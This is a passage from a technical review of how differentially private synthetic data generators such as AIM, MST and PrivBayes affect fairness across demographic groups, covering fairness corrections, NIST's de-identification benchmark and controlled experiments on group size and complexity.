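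The 2024 study also softens the earlier warning about synthetic tests. For AIM on Adult, the AUROC was 0.882 on synthetic rows and 0.886 on real ones, and the positive-rate gap differed by less than a point between the two tests. Synthetic tests were still badly misleading when the generator was poor. DP-CTGAN, a private version of CTGAN, produced almost no high earners, so the classifier trained on its data was 99.9% accurate for both sexes in the synthetic test. On real people, it was 89% accurate for women and 69% for men.

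### A bias that came back

Both studies included an altered version of COMPAS. The researchers took borderline cases and flipped equal numbers of labels in each direction, until the outcome barely depended on race. In the 2021 study, a logistic regression trained on these altered records correctly cleared (predicted would not reoffend) 69% of the people who did not reoffend, among both Black and white defendants. When trained on synthetic records that PrivBayes generated from the altered data at ε = 10, it cleared 57% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 83% of the white ones.

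MST produced a similar result in 2024. The classifier trained on real data predicted reoffending for 49% of Black and 46% of white defendants, while the one trained on MST's synthetic data predicted it for 50% and 31%. Accuracy did not fall for either group, so checking only subgroup accuracy would have missed the wider gap in predictions.

A likely explanation is that MST dropped the direct link between race and reoffending because it was weak. MST keeps the most strongly related pairs of columns, and in the altered file race and reoffending are almost unrelated overall, because the flipped labels offset the influence of prior crimes. MST would therefore tend to keep the links between race and prior crimes and between prior crimes and reoffending, but drop the direct link, which contains the offset. The old difference would then return through prior crimes. AIM and MWEM PGM, which can measure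 more marginals, kept both groups' predictions close to those of the classifier trained on real data.

### Correcting the classifier

The alternative to improving the generator is to apply corrections after it has produced the synthetic table. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight such corrections, all from the open-source fairness toolkit AIF360. They name reweighing, reject option classification and equalised-odds post-processing as the most reliable.

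Reweighing changes the training data. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every row a weight that depends on its group *s* and its outcome *c*:

$$W(s,c)=\frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)}.$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In Adult, about 24% of all people have a high income but only 11% of women do, so each high-earning woman gets a weight of about 2.2. Each high-earning man gets about 0.8. In the weighted table, both sexes have the same proportion of high earners, so a classifier trained on it is less likely to use being a woman as a sign of low income.

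Reject option classification changes the predictions. It rests on the idea that biased decisions mostly affect borderline cases (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018, *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*). The user picks a band around the decision boundary, such as predicted probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Inside the band, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable label and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. With this band, women need a score of 0.4 to count as high earners and men need 0.6.

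*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalised-odds post-processing, which also works on predictions and needs only each person's group and original prediction. For each of the four combinations of group and prediction, a linear program finds the probability of giving the positive label, so that true positive and false positive rates become equal across groups with as few errors as possible.

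Based on the rates for the classifier trained on real Adult data in the 2024 study, the linear program would change a random 6% of women's "low" predictions to "high" and a random 24% of men's "high" predictions to "low".

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners found | 40% | 44% | 58% | 44% |
| Low earners marked as high | 1% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
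| Accuracy | 92% | 87% | 80% | 78% |

Both gaps are now zero. Men's true positive rate has fallen by 14 points and women's has risen by four. Accuracy has fallen for both sexes, and women's is now below the 89% that comes from predicting "low" for all of them. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* notes that equalising true positive rates with the least loss of accuracy generally means raising the rate for the worse-served group and lowering it for the better-served one.

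### Why a correction costs no further privacy

Suppose *M* is a generator that satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, and *f* is any procedure that uses only its synthetic table, such as reweighing the rows and training a classifier. The result *f*(*M*(*D*)) falls in a set *T* exactly when *M*(*D*) is one of the tables that *f* maps into *T*. Differential privacy already limits how much changing one record in *D* can change the probability of any set of tables, so the same ε covers the classifier. Angelozzi and Arcolezi rely on this property, which holds as long as *f* never uses the real records.

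Reweighing meets that condition easily. The two corrections to predictions need a separate set of labelled people, the calibration set, to choose the band or the four probabilities. In their main experiments, Angelozzi and Arcolezi used real people, whom the privacy guarantee does not cover. When they repeated the experiments with private synthetic calibration sets, the ranking of the corrections stayed the same, although the effect of the noisier calibration was more noticeable below ε = 1.

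A synthetic calibration set brings back the problem from 2021. The correction equalises the groups in the synthetic data, so if the relation between group and outcome is different in real data, some of the gap will remain for real people.

### Which corrections held up

Angelozzi and Arcolezi used four datasets, with one pair of groups in each:

- Adult, with 47,621 people after cleaning, by sex.
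- COMPAS, with 5,050 defendants after cleaning, by race.
- ACSIncome for Utah, a newer US census survey, with 16,337 people, by sex. The task is to predict an income above the median, about $38,000.
- A simulated dataset of 30,000 people with a deliberately built-in bias.

On each dataset, they compared classifiers trained on real records and on private synthetic records, with and without a correction. The synthetic records came from AIM in the main experiments and from MST in an appendix. They used 12 values of ε from 0.05 to 20, three kinds of classifier and 20 random seeds, and always tested on real records.

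The table compares corrected and uncorrected classifiers trained on AIM's tables, over about 21,000 matched pairs of runs.

| Gap between groups | Average change after correction | Runs in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive gap | −0.119 | 73% |
| Positive-rate gap | −0.088 | 74% |
| Accuracy gap | +0.020 | 40% |

On average, the corrections narrowed the true-positive gap by about 12 points and the positive-rate gap by about nine, but widened the accuracy gap by two. These averages combine effective corrections with some that did almost nothing. The p-values for the first two rows are below 10⁻¹⁶, mostly because there were many runs. Those runs used only four datasets, and results could differ on others.

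Reject option classification narrowed the gaps most consistently, followed closely by equalised-odds post-processing. On the simulated data, reject option classification often brought the gaps close to zero, but it lowered performance by anywhere from a few percentage points to a little over ten. Reweighing consistently narrowed the positive-rate gap, did little for the true-positive gap and lowered accuracy somewhat. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which builds the fairness constraint into training, kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected classifier but narrowed the gaps less. Among the methods applied before training, the one with the smallest gaps, which replaces each person's attributes with a "fair" representation, lost the most accuracy. On COMPAS, it occasionally removed one of the two outcomes from the data, so no classifier could be trained.

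To compare the methods on one scale, the researchers combined overall performance *U* (accuracy or a related score) and a fairness gap *m* into a distance from the ideal:

$$S=\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-U)^2+\tfrac12 m^2}.$$

A lower score is better. The better of the two corrections to predictions beat the best correction to the training data in 73% of comparisons and beat the best correction during training in 79%. Its average advantages were small, at 0.020 and 0.029. This is still somewhat surprising, because *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) concluded that correcting a finished classifier is not sufficient. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that corrections to predictions do well here because they don't have to learn from the noisy rows.

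The choice of generator limited how much any correction could help. With MST, the corrections narrowed the gaps, but the classifiers remained much less accurate than corrected classifiers trained on real data, even at the weakest privacy settings.

### What happened to the minority's own accuracy?

The published averages do not include subgroup losses, and a change in the gap between groups does not reveal them. The score *S* uses overall accuracy, and the equalised-odds example above shows that a model can satisfy equalised odds perfectly while giving both groups worse results. Angelozzi and Arcolezi have released their code and experimental results, so the subgroup losses should be fairly easy to calculate.

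Whether the loss can be corrected probably depends on its kind. Reject option classification gives each group its own cutoff but leaves the ranking within the group unchanged, so it can help when the classifier ranks women well but its cutoff for them is too high. That may be roughly the situation with AIM in the 2024 study. About 79% of the women marked as high earners really were, almost the same as with real data (80%), but the classifier marked fewer of them. With MWEM PGM, the figure was 71%, and the classifier also found fewer high-earning women. A lower cutoff would find more of them but would probably reduce that percentage further. Reweighing has a similar limit, because it gives the synthetic women more weight without making them more realistic. Changing the generator, for example by fitting one per group, at least acts on the relations in the synthetic data.

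The groups in these experiments are also large. The smaller group in each real dataset has thousands of people, while the smallest groups in the hospital experiments had a few dozen. Angelozzi and Arcolezi needed exactly two groups per dataset, so they removed every COMPAS defendant who was neither African-American nor Caucasian.

The corrections probably wouldn't work as well for much smaller groups, because there would be few people to calibrate them on. The calibration set for Adult has about 9,500 people, so a group that made up 1% of the population would account for about 95 of them. If 11% of those had a high income, the correction would depend on the classifier's results for about ten people.

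Both corrections to predictions require each person's sex or race when the decision is made, and people with the same score can get different decisions because of it. Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing to avoid this by using the sensitive attribute only in training. A lender or employer who is not allowed to use sex or race in individual decisions could use reweighing, but not the two corrections that narrowed the gaps most.

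## The NIST benchmark: why a group's size is not the whole story

Women make up a third of the Adult dataset, so group size alone doesn't easily explain why they lost slightly more than men when AIM generated the synthetic table. Another possible explanation is how a group's members are spread across combinations of attributes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a benchmark around this idea.

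### Three extracts and an archive

In the Collaborative Research Cycle, which began in 2023, NIST publishes small tables of census survey records, invites anyone to run a de-identification method on them, scores every result with the same tool and puts the results in a public archive. De-identification here means any processing that turns records about people into a table meant to be safe to share. It includes generating synthetic data, with or without differential privacy, and older methods that keep the real rows but swap, blur or delete some values.

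Sen, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms*, describe the data. The rows come from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. The survey file has more than 400 columns, of which NIST kept 20 and added four simplified ones, such as income decile within the state. There are three extracts:

| Extract | Records | Where the people live | Racial make-up |
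|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 7,634 | Five areas north and west of Boston | 89% white, 7% Asian, 2% Black |
| Texas | 9,276 | Six areas around Dallas–Fort Worth | 85% white, 7% Black, 3% Asian |
| National | 27,254 | 20 areas across the country | 56% white, 22% Black, 9% Asian |

The tables are deliberately small because the data in earlier NIST competitions were so large and complex that nobody could easily work out why a method had failed. The National extract builds on a set of difficult areas that the Census Bureau used when designing the privacy protection for the 2020 census.

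The Census Bureau had already swapped some values in the "real" rows and released only a sample. The most diverse extract is also by far the largest, so a difference in results between extracts could come from diversity or size.

In late 2023, the archive held 453 processed tables from 33 techniques. Of these, 258 were differentially private, 139 were synthetic but not differentially private, and 56 came from the older methods. NIST's *PETs Testbeds* page, last updated in October 2026, lists the total as over 500 and still invites contributions.

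### How a group disperses

Sen and colleagues call the problem subpopulation dispersal. A table divides people into cells, one for each combination of values that occurs in the data. Adding a column splits a cell unless everyone in it has the same value in that column. A group therefore stays in a few large cells if its attributes predict each other well, but spreads over many small ones if they don't.

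To measure this, let *F* be a person's combination of values in the existing columns and *X* the value in the new one. The entropy *H*(*X*) is how unpredictable *X* is, in bits. It is 0 if everyone has the same value and log₂ 5, about 2.32, if five values are equally common. *H*(*X*|*F*) is the unpredictability that remains for someone who already knows *F*. The uncertainty coefficient is the fraction of the entropy that *F* removes:

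$$U(X\mid F)=\frac{H(X)-H(X\mid F)}{H(X)}.$$

It is 1 if *F* determines *X* completely and 0 if the two are independent. The dispersal ratio is the number of cells the group fills after the column is added, divided by the number it filled before.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each fill ten cells of 100 people. The publisher then adds a column with five equally common values.

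| | Predictable group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty coefficient | 1 | 0 |
| Cells after the new column | 10 cells of 100 | 50 cells of 20 |
| Dispersal ratio | 1 | 5 |
| People left if the publisher deletes cells under 25 | 1,000 | 0 |

The groups are the same size and the deletion rule treats every cell alike, but it deletes all of one group and none of the other. Size still matters, because a group's average cell size is its total size divided by the number of cells it fills. A perfectly predictable group of 200 people in the same ten cells would also have 20 people per cell, so the rule would delete it too.

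Random noise does less damage than deletion. Suppose a private generator adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to all 50 possible cells of each group and clips negative counts to zero, as PrivBayes does. The noise shifts a count by 10 on average, which is a tenth of a cell of 100 and half of a cell of 20. The total error is about 470 people for the independent group and 300 for the predictable one. Two-thirds of the predictable group's error comes from invented people in the 40 cells that it leaves empty. The independent group still fares worse, but the size of the gap depends on the method.

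Generators without privacy noise may also struggle in these sparse parts of a table.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem sets a lower and an upper limit on the dispersal ratio. Both limits rise as the new attribute becomes more independent of the existing ones, provided its entropy stays the same. The lower limit is

$$\text{dispersal ratio}\;\ge\;\frac{2^{\,H(F)+(1-U)\,H(X)}}{\text{cells filled before}}.$$

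In the example it is exact, giving 1 for the predictable group and 5 for the independent one. The upper limit is much looser. It is 33 for the predictable group, although a column with five values can multiply the number of cells by at most five.

The theorem orders the limits, not the ratios, so a more predictable group can still fill more cells. Take a third group of 1,000, again in ten cells of 100. In each cell, 96 people have the value predicted from their cell, and the other four each have a different one of the remaining values. The uncertainty coefficient is 0.86, close to full predictability, yet the group fills 50 cells, as many as the independent group. The deletion rule would remove only 40 of its members. The share of a group's members in small cells would therefore be a better guide to harm than the dispersal ratio, which counts a cell of one and a cell of 96 equally.

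How the publisher codes the columns also affects dispersal. The survey's race column has one code for Asian people but four for Native Americans, so Native Americans start out in more and smaller cells, regardless of how their attributes are related. Merging codes would reduce some of this dispersal but remove detail that a user might need.

### The scoring tool

SDNist, NIST's scoring software, compares a processed table with the extract it came from. To compute its central measure, the k-marginal score, the software takes many small tables of counts, each for *k* attributes (usually three), and measures how much the real and processed versions overlap. Howarth and Task explain in *Data Deidentification Research and Resources from the NIST Collaborative Research Cycle* that 0 means no overlap and 1,000 means identical distributions. A score of 900 means, roughly, that a tenth of the rows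 would have to move to another cell to match the real table.

Raw scores are hard to compare across sets of attributes, so SDNist also converts them into an equivalent subsample. A table with an equivalent subsample of 10% is about as far from the real data as a random tenth of the real rows. This conversion can change how methods rank. Among the examples that Sen and colleagues chose, MST scored 969 on ten attributes, which is equivalent to a 10% sample. CART, a method based on decision trees, scored 935 on 21 attributes, which is equivalent to a sample of about 40%.

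Other checks look for impossible people, such as infants with high school diplomas or prison inmates who own their homes. For privacy, SDNist reports the unique exact match rate, the percentage of people with a unique combination of attributes in the real table whose exact combination also appears in the processed one. A match isn't proof of copying, since a good generator can produce a plausible combination by chance, but a very high rate is a bad sign. One table in the archive, a simple set of noisy counts, satisfied differential privacy at ε = 10 but matched 100% of the unique people and reproduced the real data almost exactly.

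NIST supplies the three extracts with SDNist and expects users to submit tables made from them, so a hospital can't run its own synthetic records through the software without adapting it.

### The four largest race-and-sex groups

Sen and colleagues used the archive to check whether dispersed groups do worse in practice. They took tables made from the National extract with ten mostly demographic attributes, and scored the four largest combinations of race and sex separately. Given the extract's make-up, these are white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Each score came from tables of four attributes, including race and sex. More dispersed groups generally scored lower, but some methods did about equally well for all four groups.

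The appendix lists 30 processed tables. The gap between the groups' scores, presumably the highest minus the lowest, ranges from 1 to 157 points, with a median of 61. The table below shows some of the 30, along with two random samples of the real rows that NIST included for comparison. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) adjusts a table of counts until it matches a chosen set of marginals.

| Method | Overall score | Gap between groups | Unique people matched |
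|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of real rows | 887 | 75 | 5% |
| Random 40% of real rows | 967 | 23 | 40% |
| IPF, ε = 10 | 904 | 157 | 15% |
| MST, ε = 1 | 898 | 108 | 12% |
| MST, ε = 10 | 906 | 101 | 14% |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 938 | 77 | 14% |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 964 | 46 | 19% |
| TVAE | 799 | 64 | 9% |
| Bayesian network, no privacy noise | 901 | 12 | 23% |
| CART, no privacy noise | 968 | 25 | 25% |

IPF and the Bayesian network have almost the same overall score, but the gap between groups is 13 times wider with IPF. Anyone choosing between them on the overall score alone would miss this difference.

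Even the 5% random sample, which contains no synthetic data, has a gap of 75 points, because it includes only about 150 Black women and 380 white women. A generator's gap is therefore more informative when compared with that of a random sample with a similar overall score. By that standard, CART treated the groups about as evenly as random sampling did. AIM at ε = 10 had twice the gap of the 40% sample, and MST at ε = 10 had a wider gap than the 5% sample despite a better overall score.

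When ε rose from 1 to 10, MST's gap hardly changed, while AIM's fell from 77 to 46. This suggests that MST's gap comes mostly from measuring so few pairs of variables, and that AIM's comes partly from noise. Because MST measures so few pairs, it can miss a relation that holds in one group and not in another, however little noise it adds.

A model with a smaller gap can still produce less faithful records for every group. The Bayesian network's gap is half of CART's, but its overall score is 67 points lower, so even the group CART served worst probably got more faithful records than any group got from the Bayesian network.

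Tables with smaller gaps also tended to have more matches. Every processed table with a gap under 30 matched at least 22% of the unique people, and the one with a gap of 1 matched 99.99% of them. Those counts imply that about 14,900 of the 27,254 people (55%) have a combination of ten attributes that no one else in the extract shares. Sen and colleagues found no method in the archive that combined high fidelity, similar results for all four groups and few matches on these attributes.

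The selection of tables is a little unclear. Sen and colleagues say they included only tables at least as faithful as a 15% sample, but the list contains the 5% sample.

### Size or dispersal?

This experiment doesn't separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of its dispersion. The National extract has roughly 7,600 white people and 3,000 Black people of each sex. Sen and colleagues describe Black women as the more dispersed group, but they are also a much smaller group than white women. Either fact alone would lower their score, so the gap in the 5% sample could come from both.

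A cleaner test would draw the same number of people from each group before running the generators, so that group size could not explain any remaining gap. Andrey and colleagues deliberately varied a group's complexity, which comes closer to identifying the cause.

The theory still holds, since it follows from counting cells, but it is uncertain how much of a real group's loss dispersal explains. Sen and colleagues report that the behaviour is not specific to race and sex, and is similar when the population is split by sex and disability or by employment sector.

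### Education and income

SDNist also fits a straight line relating education to income decile for each group. In the real extract, this relation is stronger for some groups than for others, which is one source of dispersal. Sen and colleagues compared the lines for white men and Black women across seven methods.

CART and MST did well overall but made the relation between education and income too strong for Black women, so their tables contained too many Black women with both advanced education and a high income. An analyst who used these tables to study inequality would see a smaller difference between the groups than exists. This probably happens, at least with MST, because it measures education and income for everyone together and so applies the majority's pattern to Black women.

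The worst methods showed little difference between the groups. Among them, ADS-GAN produced a table with no children, and PACSynth, a private method that also removes rare combinations, erased people with graduate degrees among both white men and Black women. This is another case of levelling down, but in the records rather than in a classifier's predictions.

### Since 2023

NIST has since added a second benchmark, based on a survey of business owners, with 130 columns and 161,000 records. In 2025 it also ran an exercise in which teams tried to reconstruct individuals from processed tables. NIST's *Understanding Data Deidentification* presents both. Outside researchers also use the original extracts. For example, *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) treated the National extract as private data and the Massachusetts extract as public data that could help a private generator. The public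 data therefore came from a few mostly white communities and the private data from a much more diverse population, which would be a good setting to look for subgroup losses.

NIST's *CRC Research Acceleration Bundle* summarises the archive by method and has no scores by group. At ε = 10, AIM's tables are on average as faithful as a 35% random sample of the real rows, compared with 20% for MST, 4% for PrivBayes and 2% for PATE-GAN. NIST warns that the summary isn't a leaderboard, partly because teams ran the methods on different sets of attributes. PrivBayes did slightly better at ε = 1 (4.9%) than at ε = 10 (3.8%), which looks wrong because the second setting should add less noise. This could be chance, or a bug of the kind that auditors have found in the same library's PrivBayes.

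The team that won the 2025 exercise has published results by group, though for privacy and not accuracy. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) attacked synthetic versions of Adult, trying to recover people's hidden attributes from their known ones. With the diffusion model TabDDPM, the attack scored seven times as high for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 1.1% of the records, as for white people. Few synthetic rows share such a person's combination of attributes, so those rows point back to one individual. With a method that deletes rare combinations, the attack scored only 4 for the same small group and 30 for white people, because the method had removed many of the group's records. MST, which adds noise to protect everyone alike, spread the risk fairly evenly. Without such noise, a dispersed group may be easier to attack or lose many of its records, depending on the method.

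### From fidelity to accuracy

Nearly all of NIST's measures concern group fidelity. SDNist trains a classifier only to tell real rows from processed ones. The extracts have no outcome column, and Sen and colleagues say they did not design the extracts for classification.

Low fidelity for a dispersed group need not mean a large subgroup loss. Generators have trouble reproducing weak relations between attributes, but those relations are also of little use to a classifier. If education barely predicts a group's income, a classifier trained on the real records gains little from it, so one trained on synthetic records loses little when the relation is missing. The greater danger is a generator that makes a weak relation strong. A classifier trained on the MST table could learn to predict, with high confidence, a high income for too many well-educated Black women.

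The archive now contains most of what is needed to measure this. NIST has added records from the 2018 survey with the same columns and areas, and none of the people in them appear in the 2019 extracts. A researcher could choose an outcome, such as an income in the top three deciles, and train one classifier on the real 2019 rows and one on each archived table that has the necessary columns. Testing the classifiers on the 2018 records would give the subgroup loss for several hundred tables. The four largest groups would each have thousands of test records, enough to detect losses of a few points.

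## Income prediction for Black and white Americans: separating the causes

In the NIST data, Black women are a more dispersed and much smaller group than white women, and either difference could explain why generators perform worse for them. To separate the two, Andrey and colleagues created artificial populations in which they could change a group's size without changing its complexity, or the reverse. They then looked for the same effects in census records of about 490,000 Black and white Americans, with income as the outcome to predict.

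### Equal losses as a definition of fairness

Most research on fair synthetic data tries to improve on the real records, for example by removing a link between sex and income. Andrey and colleagues treat the real records as correct and ask whether a synthetic table substitutes for them equally well in every group. If it doesn't, the generator has a disparate impact. The term comes from US discrimination law, where it refers to a neutral-looking rule that hurts one group more than others.

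Their definition has three parts for the user to fill in. The function *f* is whatever the user does with a table, such as training a classifier on it. The score *u* measures how well the result works on real test records. The tolerance τ is how much inequality the user will accept. Let *D* be the real table, *D̃* the synthetic one, and *T*ₖ the real test records of group *k*. The generator has no disparate impact if, for every pair of groups *k* and *s*,

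$$\Big|\big[u(f(\tilde D),T_k)-u(f(D),T_k)\big]-\big[u(f(\tilde D),T_s)-u(f(D),T_s)\big]\Big|\le\tau .$$

Each square bracket is the change in usefulness for one group when the user switches from real to synthetic data. If *f* trains a classifier and *u* is its AUROC, the bracket is the subgroup loss with the sign reversed, and the condition becomes |*L*ₖ − *L*ₛ| ≤ τ. A synthetic table that lowers AUROC by 1.2 points for white men and 2.0 points for Black men would pass with a tolerance of one point and fail with a tolerance of half a point. If *f* instead leaves the table unchanged and *u* is its distance from the real records, the same formula tests group fidelity.

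Equal losses don't change the fairness gap, so a classifier can pass the test without working equally well for everyone. A table that lowers every group's score by 20 points also passes, so the test is only useful alongside the size of the losses.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Approximation error is the error that remains no matter how many records a generator has, because the generator can produce only some distributions. In MST's tree, for example, two columns that are not neighbours are related only through the columns between them, so MST gets a group wrong if the real pattern in that group is more complicated. The opening section's invented example of minority graduates also shows approximation error, because the generator could not represent a separate rate of high incomes for them.

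Estimation error occurs when a generator could represent the pattern but estimates it inaccurately. The generator may have too few records, or privacy noise may have distorted its counts. It may also have measured the wrong relations, since most generators select them with quick step-by-step rules that don't always find the best set.

As a group gets smaller, the error from privacy noise grows faster than sampling error, which comes from chance in who ended up in the data. Suppose 30% of people have a high income in a group of 36,000 and in a group of 4,000. Sampling gives the measured rate a standard error of 0.24 percentage points in the large group and 0.72 in the small one, three times as much. Privacy noise with a standard deviation of 30 people shifts the rate by about 0.08 points in the large group and 0.75 in the small one, nine times as much.

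More records or weaker privacy protection reduce estimation error but not approximation error, so a loss that stays the same when the noise is removed probably comes from the generator's design.

### Four invented populations

In the controlled experiment, each person has six yes-or-no attributes, one of which is their group (0 or 1). Andrey and colleagues fixed a diagram of which attributes depend on which, chose the probabilities at random to create many example populations, and drew tables of 40,000 records. They reused the same random probabilities in each setting below, so differences between settings don't come from chance differences in those probabilities.

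| Setting | Group 1's share | Group 1's pattern | Which group the generators served worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | One more link than group 0; only MST is too simple for it | Either, depending on the example |
| Fewer samples | 10% | As in the base setting | Group 1, with every generator |
| Higher complexity | 50% | Too complicated for a network with two parents per attribute | Group 1, when the generator was too simple |
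| Double disadvantage | 10% | As in higher complexity | Group 1, often by more than in either setting above |

(One sentence in their results swaps the two groups, apparently by mistake. The table follows their description of the set-up.)

They measured fidelity with the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{\omega}|P(\omega)-Q(\omega)|,$$

which is the fraction of rows that would have to change for the synthetic distribution to match the real one. Subtracting group 0's distance from group 1's gives the gap. The generators were MST, PrivBayes and AIM at ε of 1, 10 and 100, versions of MST and AIM without privacy noise, and GreedyBayes. GreedyBayes is a relative of PrivBayes that adds no noise and lets the user set the maximum number of parents, here two, three or four.

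The table's last column describes the runs with little or no privacy noise. In these runs, smaller size alone was enough to put a group at a disadvantage, though the effect could be very small. PrivBayes at ε = 100 was almost perfect, and the gap between the groups never exceeded 0.01, but it always disadvantaged the smaller group.

A difference in complexity alone also produced a gap between the groups when the generator was too simple. MST and GreedyBayes with two parents rarely treated the groups differently in the base setting but nearly always favoured the simpler group in the higher-complexity setting. The evidence is weaker for generators flexible enough to represent both groups. GreedyBayes often chose a network that did not quite match the true one. This sometimes hurt one group and sometimes the other, but the gaps were larger when group 1 did worse.

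Without noise, AIM performed about equally well for both groups in the base and higher-complexity settings. But its gap was larger in the double-disadvantage setting than in the fewer-samples setting, so the extra complexity hurt group 1 only when the group was also small. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM selected a structure that suited the majority and was too simple for the minority.

### Why AIM's choices tend to follow the majority

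The way AIM chooses marginals makes this suggestion plausible. In each round, *AIM* gives every candidate table of counts *r* a score,

$$q_r=w_r\Big(\lVert M_r(D)-M_r(\hat p)\rVert_1-\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\,n_r\Big).$$

The first term inside the brackets is the number of people the current model puts in the wrong cells of that table. The second is the error that measuring the table would introduce, which grows with the noise σ and the number of cells *n*ᵣ. The weight *w*ᵣ reflects how relevant the table is to what the user asked for. AIM then picks a table at random, with tables with high scores much more likely to be chosen.

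The first term is a count of people, so a mistake about a small group adds little to the score. In an invented example, a dataset of 100,000 people has 5,000 minority members. The current model gets the overall relation between occupation and income right but gives the minority the majority's pattern, which puts a fifth of minority members in the wrong cell. This adds 2,000 to the first term. Because the overall counts are right, the majority's counts are off by the same amount in the opposite direction, which adds another 2,000. Measuring race, occupation and income together would correct the mistake, but that table has 100 cells, and with σ = 60 the expected noise is about 4,800. The noise exceeds the total error of 4,000, so the score is negative and AIM will probably measure something else. If the minority had 10,000 members with the same distortion, the error would be 8,000 and the score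 clearly positive.

Without privacy noise, the penalty almost disappears. But AIM makes a limited number of measurements and still ranks relations that matter to few people below those that matter to many.

### What privacy noise added

With privacy noise, AIM and PrivBayes both did better for the majority whenever the groups differed in size. At ε = 1, AIM also did worse for the more complex group when the groups were equally large, which it had not done without noise. This is probably because the noise affects which marginals AIM chooses, and a complex group has more relations to miss. PrivBayes did not have this problem. MST's results hardly changed with ε, because its approximation error was much larger than any error the noise could add.

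AIM was unexpectedly less faithful at ε = 10 and ε = 100 than at ε = 1 or without noise, and the gap between groups widened, this time in favour of group 1. Andrey and colleagues attribute this to a feature called annealing. If AIM learns little in a round, it halves the noise for the next round, which then uses four times as much of the privacy budget. When too little budget remains for two more rounds, AIM uses all of it in one.

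The experiment's settings probably made this worse. The published version of AIM plans 16 rounds per attribute, but the controlled experiment used two to save computing time. With six attributes, that makes 12 rounds, and the one-way counts at the start use almost half the budget. Under the published algorithm, one uninformative round after that is enough to trigger the final round, so the whole model could rest on two measurements beyond the one-way counts. With 16 rounds per attribute, AIM would make at least four. The early exit is a property of AIM itself, but people who run it with the default settings should see less of it.

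### The census records

For real data, Andrey and colleagues used the American Community Survey through a tool that Ding, Hardt and colleagues introduced in *Retiring Adult* (2021) to replace the Adult dataset. Ding and colleagues criticize Adult partly for its $50,000 income threshold. In 1994, that was the 76th percentile of income in the whole population but the 88th among Black people, so nearly all Black people in Adult fall below it. A standard logistic regression is 91.4% accurate for them and 85% accurate overall. Ding and colleagues also found that the size of fairness gaps, and how well corrections worked, changed a lot with the threshold.

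Their newer income task keeps the $50,000 threshold for comparability, but in the 2018 survey always predicting a low income was right only 63% of the time. The task covers people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100. Andrey and colleagues do not give the income threshold they used.

The researchers divided about 490,000 people from five states into white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They randomly split these people ten times into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For each split, every generator produced 500,000 synthetic records with 12 categorical columns. The researchers trained XGBoost classifiers on either the real or the synthetic records and tested them all on the same real people. The comparison slightly favours the real data, because the final model trained on real data also used the validation records, which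 the generators were not trained on. With this many records, the extra 10% probably made little difference.

The Black groups are small, though the paper's main text gives this little attention. The group sizes that would produce the published overall accuracies are about 48% white men, 43% white women, 4% Black men and 5% Black women. The training data would then include roughly 17,000 Black men and 190,000 white men. The smallest group here is far larger than any group in the hospital experiments.

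### Three times the distance, less than twice the loss

With AIM at ε = 1, the synthetic data was worse for Black men than for white men, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Andrey and colleagues computed the total variation distance between the real and synthetic data for every pair of columns within each group and averaged it. The average was 0.0286 for white men, which means that about 2.9% of their rows would have to change, on average, for a pair of columns to match the real data. For Black men it was 0.0860, three times as large. The AUROC loss was only 1.7 times as large for Black men, at 2.04 points compared with 1.20 for white men.

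| AIM, ε = 1 | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real two-way marginals (× 100) | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| Loss in AUROC | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Loss in area under precision–recall curve | 1.48 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.92 |
| Loss in accuracy | 1.40 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| Loss in balanced accuracy | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 0.77 |

Part of the difference in distance is unavoidable. As with NIST's random samples of real rows, the mismatch from chance is about three times as large for a group with a tenth of the members, so even a perfect generator would have a larger distance for Black men. But the best generator in the experiment got Black men's distance down to 2.92, so chance explains at most about a third of the 8.60.

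The rest of the distance is real distortion, but much of it has little effect on a classifier. The distance counts an error in the relation between marital status and birthplace as heavily as one between education and income, though only the second relation helps much in predicting income. Andrey and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and add that a badly modelled column can be harmless to a classifier but still make the data look unrealistic or even prejudiced to a human reader. The classifier can also learn about Black men from everyone else's records, as with the Asian patients missing from TVAE's diabetes table.

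Training on synthetic data still lowers AUROC more for Black men than for white men. The model trained on real data has an AUROC of 88.2 for white men and 87.2 for Black men, a gap of about 0.9 points. Training on AIM's synthetic table widens the gap to 1.8 points.

The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. White men lose the most balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of high earners and low earners classified correctly, and Black women lose the least. Both accuracy measures depend on the classifier's cutoff between high and low earners, but AUROC does not. A synthetic table can therefore worsen the ranking within a group while shifting the cutoff in a way that partly compensates. Someone who chose a measure after seeing the results could report almost any order of groups. The differences are also small, and Andrey and colleagues describe the standard deviations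 as low but don't print them, so the gap between 1.25 and 1.33 is weak evidence of a real difference.

### MST and the order of the groups

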